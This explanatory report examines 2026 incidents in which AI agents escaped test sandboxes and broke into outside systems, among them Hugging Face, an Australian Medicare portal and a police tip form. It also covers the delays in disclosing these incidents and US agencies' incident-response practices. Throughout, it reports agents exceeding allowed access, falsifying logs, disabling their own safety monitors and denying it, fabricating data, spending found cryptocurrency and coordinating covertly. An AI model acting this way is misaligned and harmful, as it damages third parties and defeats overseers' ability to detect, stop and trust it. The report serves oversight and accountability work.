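More importantly, on 21 July OpenAI did not mention the sightings in May, the alert in June or the rebuilt server. Pressure for a fuller account grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident, and that the company was promising a technical report without giving a date. Fortune (2026) also noted that the detailed timeline Hugging Face published on 28 July was 23 pages long, while OpenAI's accompanying update was seven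 bullet points. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) observed that readers were still waiting to hear how the agents had got out of the sandbox.

The Black Hat talk supplied much of the earlier history, including the outage in July. Willison's timeline of the talk doesn't mention the team that saw the behaviour in late May or the 27 June decision to let the run continue, both of which are in the 26 August report. Cruise had also left the most damaging fact for later. OpenAI had a better excuse for the delay, since it was reconstructing the work of hundreds of agents, and it eventually published the damaging facts itself.

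OpenAI judged the early signals differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead, which admits fault where the report's wording does not.

All of these accounts rely on logs, and agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its own monitors use. The main dates are probably reliable, because Hugging Face's records independently support many of them, but future investigators may not be able to assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

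### New rules for stopping a test

Of the many security improvements listed in OpenAI's report, the changes to its incident process bear most directly on timing. Staff who receive one of the most serious kinds of alert, day or night, now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the people on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would have needed to establish that the alert was a false alarm.

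The company is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger, which would have covered the message board. It is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert.

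OpenAI has put much of its effort into monitoring agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It already had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

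That estimate is plausible but optimistic, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and tuned the monitors on examples of this kind of behaviour. An alert also only helps if somebody acts on it. Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the test run. The 30-minute rule addresses that weakness more directly than better detection does, provided staff don't get into the habit of declaring false alarms when a test is running late.

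### Pauses, restarts and another escape

The recovery has no single date. OpenAI first resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents escaped containment again within a day. After the breach, OpenAI restored work in stages, approving each kind of workload separately, with tighter limits on network access.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

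The second restart lasted only slightly longer than the first. On 20 September an agent in a training run again got past the controls on internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), from the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. AP linked this wider pause to OpenAI's separate discovery that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

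If the Press Trust of India is right about the trigger, OpenAI responded quite differently in September than it had in June. In June, several agents controlled a server and staff let their test continue. In September, a single agent reached the internet, and within days OpenAI had stopped work far beyond that run. This is the change one would hope to see, but one comparison can't show that the new process works, especially since a Senate subcommittee was investigating the company by then.

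### The Senate, the FTC and California

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman announcing an investigation. He asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October, as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both that it had already investigated at length and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

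Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents now do too much too quickly for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents like this one. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators ended without agreeing on next steps. Hawley proposed a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It was not clear when he would introduce it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

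On the day of the hearing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry, which people have associated with the breach, had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. If so, the inquiry isn't evidence of how quickly the FTC reacts to such incidents.

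California went furthest, and by mid-November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI. Bonta, who was already investigating xAI over Grok's images, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without adequate supervision, that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore foreseeable, and that the company misled the public. He is relying partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

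As far as is publicly known, neither the Senate nor the FTC inquiry had led to a finding by early December 2026, and no court had ruled on California's claims. The engineering response to the breach had taken days and the technical report five weeks, but official findings were taking much longer, as they had with Cruise and Grok.

### Whether OpenAI was too slow

Hawley's central accusation is that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". He cited the review by Wijk and colleagues, but they did not examine OpenAI's response or establish when the company learned of the behaviour, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes. OpenAI's own account of its 27 June decision is better evidence for his charge.

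That evidence supports part of the accusation. Some people at OpenAI knew in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, and others knew in June that agents were exchanging messages and moving around the internal network. Nothing published so far shows that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July. Saying that "OpenAI knew" fails to separate the earlier incidents from the attack, and treats what a few employees knew as if the whole company knew it. These distinctions don't excuse the company, since a developer is responsible for making sure that such knowledge reaches the people who can stop a test.

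OpenAI can fairly say that hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were. Tests like ExploitGym are bound to set off alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Perrow's objection to accident inquiries applies here too, but with less force than usual, because the responders in June noticed the alert, found out what the agents were doing, and wrongly judged it acceptable.

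OpenAI's response after the alert of 19 July is much easier to defend. Five and a half hours was too long to leave the agents active in the network, given what they did in that time, but OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face within 36 hours and announced it a day later. Cruise, by comparison, took more than three weeks to acknowledge that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI stopped its agents on 5 July, when it took the server away from them, but they got out again as soon as the tests resumed. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests stopped until it understood why agents kept trying to leave. The restart on 7 July therefore looks like a worse mistake than letting the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI had learned only two days earlier that agents had taken over one of its servers, and it resumed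 the tests after fixing the server. Waiting a few more weeks would have delayed some internal measurements, and the model that later led the attack was never meant for release.

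## Breaches found weeks or months later

Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its systems within days, and its records helped OpenAI work out whose agents they were. Other organisations that AI agents got into during 2026 noticed nothing and found out only when a developer searched its own old logs and contacted them, sometimes months later. Such a delay consists of the time the developer takes to find the incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. The best-documented example comes from Australia.

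### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending during an evaluation tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

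OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to give the server instructions without logging in. The agent read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access to the server. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the portal does not handle individual medical records or payments.

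| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
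| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | about 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and the email to 10 September, which are 84 days apart. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia, so the true interval was just under 83 days. The one-day error makes no difference here, but it would matter a good deal for a reporting deadline of 24 or 72 hours.

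### Fifty-four days to find it, 29 to report it

OpenAI's logs had recorded what the agent did, but the company found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using some 7,000 specialised chips to have AI models read about 50 petabytes of data.

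The size of the search explains why it was slow once it began, but not why nobody had noticed the breach in June. Two other failures suggest part of the reason. Also in June, another OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website that had initially blocked it. A second AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the answers correct without consistently flagging how the agent had got them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI also found that when an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, its process for handling alerts had sometimes taken this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside service. Both checks gave too much weight to whether the agent succeeded at its task, which is a poor guide to whether it broke into something along the way.

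The 29 days between discovery and notification are harder to defend. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument for longer reporting windows, which is sound in some cases. But Services Australia gained little from the wait. Its flawed portal stayed online, and its staff confirmed the flaw within four days of seeing the email, a period that included a weekend. Kwon conceded that it would have been better to "inform even with partial information".

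OpenAI also used a poor channel to report the breach. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The message arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff found it about 35 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. Kwon said OpenAI staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That may be why the agency first handled the breach as an ordinary software flaw and rated its impact as "low". The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, the day a minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute.

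Services Australia was also responsible for some of the delay. The portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email arrived. But even if staff had closed it within an hour of the email's arrival, it would have been online for 83 days after the breach instead of 88.

Once the portal was offline, the Australian side wanted to control when the breach was disclosed. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff read that OpenAI had begun publishing incidents on a fixed schedule, and asked whether this one would be included. The agency's chief information security officer replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The portal had by then been offline for three days, which weakens the reason companies often give for such silence, that publicity would help attackers. Officials seem to have been more worried that OpenAI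 would announce the breach before the government was ready.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the breach. Kwon agreed with the committee's suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email, so OpenAI could probably have hidden it by saying nothing.

### What other searches turned up

Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests in July. On 30 July it announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It had added a fourth case by September. Hindustan Times reports that all four happened because the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake:

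- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.

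A later Anthropic case was less harmful but took longer to find. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

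Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. It told the police on 7 October, met them the next day and published a report the day after that. The police said it was "unacceptable" that detecting and reporting the tip had taken more than two months. Anthropic also told them it had shut down the automated process that sent the tip after finding it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The process could therefore probably have sent more forms throughout those 72 days. The tip did no known harm because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's report included another case, in which Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The company notified every US agency involved and briefed the White House, according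 to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its models had also hacked third parties during testing. The security newsletter tl;dr sec covered the disclosure alongside Anthropic's cases in *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin'*. Google did not confirm a May breach until September.

OpenAI has published the most cases. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that four of these, all from June, appeared in a single week, and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and spent money from it. In its written reasoning, the model described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

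The dates show that a company can be quick to find an incident and slow to publish it, or the other way round.

| Incident | Onset to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 54 days | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's false tip in Philadelphia | 72 days | 11 days |
| An OpenAI model uses a password-like key that someone had left exposed online | 10 days | 114 days |
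| An OpenAI model adds unrelated instructions to its own notes | 22 days | 38 days |

The last two rows come from six incidents that OpenAI published together on 16 September. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the dates they began, and Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates OpenAI discovered them. In the case of the exposed key, the model was looking for earnings figures and couldn't get them, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to use. OpenAI found this within ten days, months before it began its review. The 114-day delay that followed happened because OpenAI had no procedure for publishing such cases promptly, not because it was searching old records.

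Companies sometimes delay disclosure while they deal with another incident. OpenAI knew for weeks that one of its models had taken over a page on a German wiki so that agents could exchange messages there, but said nothing while it dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Agents in that attack had also used a message board, so disclosing the wiki case would have helped the public understand how the behaviour spread.

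### Incidents that surfaced sooner

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took about a week to report incidents from its own tests in July. The models had tried social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access. Hindustan Times reports that the institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator has advantages over a developer here because it is already watching for bad behaviour during the test and has no product of its own to defend. But it may still be embarrassed if its test environment was at fault, so its incentives differ only partly from a developer's.

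OpenAI also became faster once it was monitoring agents as they worked. When an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the company's monitoring detected the contact about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that. The run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening, since most of the delay now came after detection. KBC reports that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

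Publication became quicker too. Under rules that OpenAI introduced in September, any employee can report a suspected incident. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* notes that larger investigations can take longer, particularly when they involve third parties. That exception is understandable, since the affected party may need time to make its systems safe, but it means there may be no fixed deadline for disclosing breaches of other people's systems, such as the Medicare portal.

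Two incidents on 3 and 6 October became public on 20 October, within 12 business days of each. In the first, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the company's chat system took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. In the second, an agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. If agents can switch off the tools meant to detect them, some future incidents will again be found only in later review, however fast the tools are when they work.

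On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a near-miss from a few weeks earlier. A model in training was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system condensed the conversation into a summary to save space. The model then looked for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned, and began writing programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026), an article written with the help of AI, adds that the model carried on even after seeing its real task, and referred to the recipient in its reasoning as an "attacker". The model never ran the programs or sent an email.

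Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour might come from training meant to make models resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that an attacker plants in text the model reads). OpenAI published the case without being sure of this. Its new rules no longer require it to establish the cause before publishing, and that alone should make some disclosures happen weeks sooner.

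### A ledger of 59 agent incidents

Manifold Security, a start-up, has tried to measure these delays across the industry. As of 30 October, its public ledger listed 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Manifold also found that the median time from discovery to disclosure was 20 days, and that a security control had caught 11 of the 59 incidents.

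Manifold has a commercial interest in finding that existing controls catch fewer than one incident in five. It sells software that monitors AI agents on companies' computers, and SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026) reports that it raised $8 million for this in March 2026. The figure is also low partly because of how the ledger works. If a company's controls stop an agent before it does any damage, the company may see nothing worth disclosing, and the success then never enters the ledger.

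Subtracting the 20-day median from the 70-day median does not reliably give the time a typical incident goes unnoticed, because the two medians usually come from different incidents. In the table of four incidents above, the incident that OpenAI discovered fastest took the longest to reach the public. Companies may also leave out the date of discovery, in which case the 20-day median would cover fewer incidents than the 70-day one.

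Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version involved. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking firm Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". That is a reasonable complaint from someone defending a network, but it depends on 70 days being the usual delay, which it probably isn't.

### Why the median can mislead

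Suppose a developer has three incidents on 1 January and three more on 1 September. It discloses both sets on the same schedule, with one incident disclosed after 10 days, one after 100 days and one after 300 days. A researcher compiles a ledger on 30 October.

| Onset | Delay | Becomes public | In the ledger on 30 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 10 days | 11 January | Yes |
| 1 January | 100 days | 11 April | Yes |
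| 1 January | 300 days | 28 October | Yes |
| 1 September | 10 days | 11 September | Yes |
| 1 September | 100 days | 10 December | No |
| 1 September | 300 days | 28 June, next year | No |

The true median delay is 100 days, but the ledger contains delays of 10, 10, 100 and 300 days, which have a median of 55. The ledger's median is 100 days for January and 10 for September, so the developer appears to have become ten times as fast, although nothing has changed. This happens because an incident enters the data only if its delay has already ended, which statisticians call right truncation.

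Manifold's ledger must have this problem. An incident that began on 1 September could appear in the 30 October edition only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Every September incident in the ledger therefore has a delay shorter than the ledger's median of 70 days, however quickly companies were disclosing incidents overall. The same caution applies to OpenAI's prompt disclosures in October and November. The company has changed its procedures, so some of the improvement is probably real, but any slower cases from those months are not public yet.

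Now suppose the developer had two more incidents on 1 January and never disclosed either. The ledger would not change, but the full list of delays for January would be 10 days, 100 days, 300 days and two that never end, so the middle value would be 300 days instead of 100.

Many incidents may be missing from the public record. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had publicly reported only 27 cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). On those figures, about two-thirds were still missing in November. The state's attorney general says OpenAI itself has admitted the total of 80, though no court has tested any of the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI told the Australian hearing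 that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. An incident can affect several organisations or none, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 80, but both are well above what OpenAI had described in public.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 340 in a month, while Manifold's ledger lists 59 over more than a year. The Centre must be counting many events that Manifold leaves out, so a median for one group may not hold for the other.

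Publishing in batches also distorts the median. If a developer finds incidents from 1 May, 1 June and 1 July and publishes them together on 1 September, the delays are 123, 92 and 62 days, with a median of 92. If it publishes a month earlier, the median falls to 61. Either way, a single decision about when to publish adds three entries to the ledger. OpenAI, for example, published six incidents together on 16 September and warned readers not to treat them as a measure of how often such behaviour occurs.

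Searches of old records also produce long delays almost automatically. A developer that starts looking in late July can't find an incident from mid-May in less than two months. Some of the 70 days may therefore reflect when developers began to search, which depended on the attack on Hugging Face. The median is a fair summary of what had become public by 30 October, but a regulator should not use it to predict when the next incident will come to light.

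A better measure would be the share of incidents beginning in a given month that had become public after a fixed period, such as six months. Outsiders can't calculate this because they don't have the full list of incidents. Developers would have to give that list to a regulator or auditor, including the cases they had decided not to publish. Even then, the list would omit any incidents the developers hadn't found.

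### Whether one disclosure leads to another

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Hugging Face breach as having "sparked a wave of admissions", and the dates are consistent with that. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed its first three cases nine days later, and Meta followed six days after that.

The best evidence that one case led to the next comes from the companies' statements. OpenAI says it found the Australian breaches because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that after the same attack his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites. It found none. For Meta and Google, the only evidence is the order of events, which could have other causes. All these developers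 were testing more capable agents at about the same time, so they might have had similar accidents and found them in the same months anyway. Journalists and politicians were also asking all of them the same questions.

An earlier case suggests that disclosure alone is not enough to prompt other developers to admit similar incidents. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside machines without permission. No comparable run of admissions followed. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, a well-known victim went public first. Other developers could see that a victim might expose them too, which gave them a reason to check for breaches before that happened.

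When a competitor describes an incident in detail, other developers learn what to search for. Before July, a team reviewing test logs might not have thought to check whether an agent had reached a real company. Afterwards the check was obvious, and it took little effort compared with the embarrassment of hearing about a breach from the victim. This suggests that after a prominent breach, other developers are likely to report similar ones within a few weeks, and that many of these will be months old.

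Lawsuits could weaken the pattern. California is using OpenAI's count of its own incidents against it, and an OpenAI spokesperson complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The complaint is self-interested, but such suits do give developers a reason not to search their logs, since a developer that never searches has no total to admit and no late notices to explain. Anthropic could tell the Australian committee that it had looked and found nothing. A company that has not looked can truthfully say only that it knows of no cases, which sounds almost the same to an outsider.

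## Response plans written for AI failures

Written plans for AI failures predate most of the failures described so far. *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, was published on 30 September 2023, two days before Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian. It covers what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. In October 2026, US agencies issued more detailed practices, mainly for AI agents that developers are still training or testing.

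### Restricting a model after release

A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapted the cybersecurity cycle into four stages:

1. Preparation. The developer decides what would trigger a restriction and who can order one, and agrees fallback arrangements with customers.
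2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff collect data on how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass worrying cases to decision-makers.
3. Execution. The developer restricts the model, informs customers and the authorities, and moves people who depend on it to a fallback.
4. Recovery and follow-up. The developer repairs the model, restores service and reviews what happened.

The available measures range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, which could mean withdrawing it from the market or even destroying it. In between, a developer can limit how often people use the model, filter its answers, remove some of its features or ban risky uses.

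O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its limit on customers' requests per hour. Users can then build agents that were impractical before, and journalists discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit, exempting pre-approved customers in critical services such as energy. It lifts the limit several months later, after adding other protections. As with GPT-4o and Grok, outsiders spot the problem first.

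They expected real companies to hesitate to restrict a model, because doing so can hurt a company's reputation, cost it money and expose it to legal claims. A company that withdraws a model as a precaution may also fall behind a rival that doesn't. They therefore recommended contracts that allow restrictions and a common approach across the industry. They also hoped that having mild measures available would make it easier to act early.

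The Grok case suggests that mild measures can also help a company avoid strong ones. X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which O'Brien and colleagues would call a user-based restriction, but subscribers could still make the images. A plan that sets triggers in advance also needs to set a minimum strength for the first measure. Otherwise, a company that wants to keep a feature can start with the weakest measure.

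The framework also assumes that the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models that anyone can download, because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

### The US agencies' ten practices

Many of the failures of summer 2026 happened during training or testing, before there was any deployment to correct. On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice for that stage in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). An executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains, so the practices apply to agents that exist now.

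The agencies define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The incident can occur in development, testing or use, and need not affect outside parties. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

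This partly addresses Anthropic and Microsoft's objection that NIST's older definition did not suit authorised agents. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in a cybersecurity incident. The word "implicit" also matters because Claude's instructions did not forbid it to submit forms, but it arguably broke an implicit rule when it sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip.

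The exclusion of adversaries is harder to apply. An agent that follows instructions an attacker has hidden has not caused a control incident under this definition. Responders often can't tell at first whether an agent acted on its own, so they may have to find the cause before they know whether the definition applies.

The table shortens the agencies' ten headings and adds examples of what each involves. Most of the examples from the third practice onwards come from a summary in National Law Review.

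| Stage | Practice | Examples of recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find flaws |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Run drills, score severity and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Security of the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs, and test the monitors by attacking them |
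| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save weights, environments and tamper-resistant logs |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Check that every control works, and replay the incident against the new ones |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even on the way to another target |
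| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

One suggestion for detection is to plant "canaries", decoys that alert staff when an agent reaches somewhere it should not be. An alert from a decoy placed outside OpenAI's cybersecurity test would have been harder to explain away than the June alert, after which responders let the run continue.

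The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. But Frances Green, a lawyer writing in National Law Review, expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If she is right, they could matter in lawsuits like California's against OpenAI, although that case concerns events from before October.

### Shutdown, restart and early disclosure

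NIST, NSA and CISA want each organisation to have a policy on when to shut agents down. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the triggers as unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with. The last trigger is useful because a company that waits for an alert before acting will not get one if an agent has switched off safety alerts or removed a monitor, as agents did in two of OpenAI's October incidents.

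*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want senior executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes more sense for restarts than for pauses, because executives who must approve a pause can delay it or refuse, as Cruise's executives did when staff asked whether to ground the fleet. Automatically shutting down the affected agents reduces that risk, because the executives then decide only whether to stop anything else.

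Before restarting, an organisation should do the following:

- Rebuild from versions of the model and software that it has verified.
- Fix or report the flaws the agent exploited.
- Confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
- Check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
- Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

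OpenAI did only part of this before it restarted its tests on 7 July. But replaying the earlier break-in might not have stopped the restart, because OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and the agents found others. The agencies advised designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find flaws, and that would probably have helped more.

For incidents during training, they add a condition they call "training-safe recovery", which says that recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect in future. Resuming training with the same rewards risks reinforcing the behaviour. OpenAI's model, for example, had earned rewards for probing its limits. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it could make the behaviour harder to detect, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses instead of stopping. In either case the monitor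 would catch less misbehaviour, so the penalty would appear to have worked.

The advice on public disclosure is much looser. "As early as feasible" rules out waiting for convenience, but a company can nearly always say it needed more facts. OpenAI gave that explanation for waiting 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The agencies do treat reporting as ongoing throughout a response, so a developer following their advice would not wait to report until the investigation was over.

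### Whether to investigate or stop the agent first

The agencies list evidence as practice 5 and shutdown as practice 6. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) joins the two with the word "then", which suggests that investigators act before the shutdown. The agencies' list does not use that word, and they ask organisations to apply the practices continuously, so the numbering does not establish which comes first.

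The main reason to collect evidence first is that a shutdown can destroy it. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, including the record of which programs were running and what they were connected to. This loss is more serious with AI because a model may respond differently when investigators recreate the same conditions, a problem ExecutiveGov reports from NIST's workshop. The weights also keep changing during training, so the version that misbehaved may be lost unless someone saved it.

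Watching an agent for longer can also reveal other agents working with it. If the leaders of OpenAI's response on 5 July had studied the agents' message board before the rebuild wiped it, they might have realised that many agents were cooperating.

But the agents can do a lot of damage while investigators watch. OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster in the hours between the 19 July alert and the first shutdown. NIST's 2012 guide warned against delaying containment to gather evidence, because the attacker could reach other systems and the organisation could be liable. Delay can also spoil the evidence, since agents may falsify their records, as some of OpenAI's tried to do.

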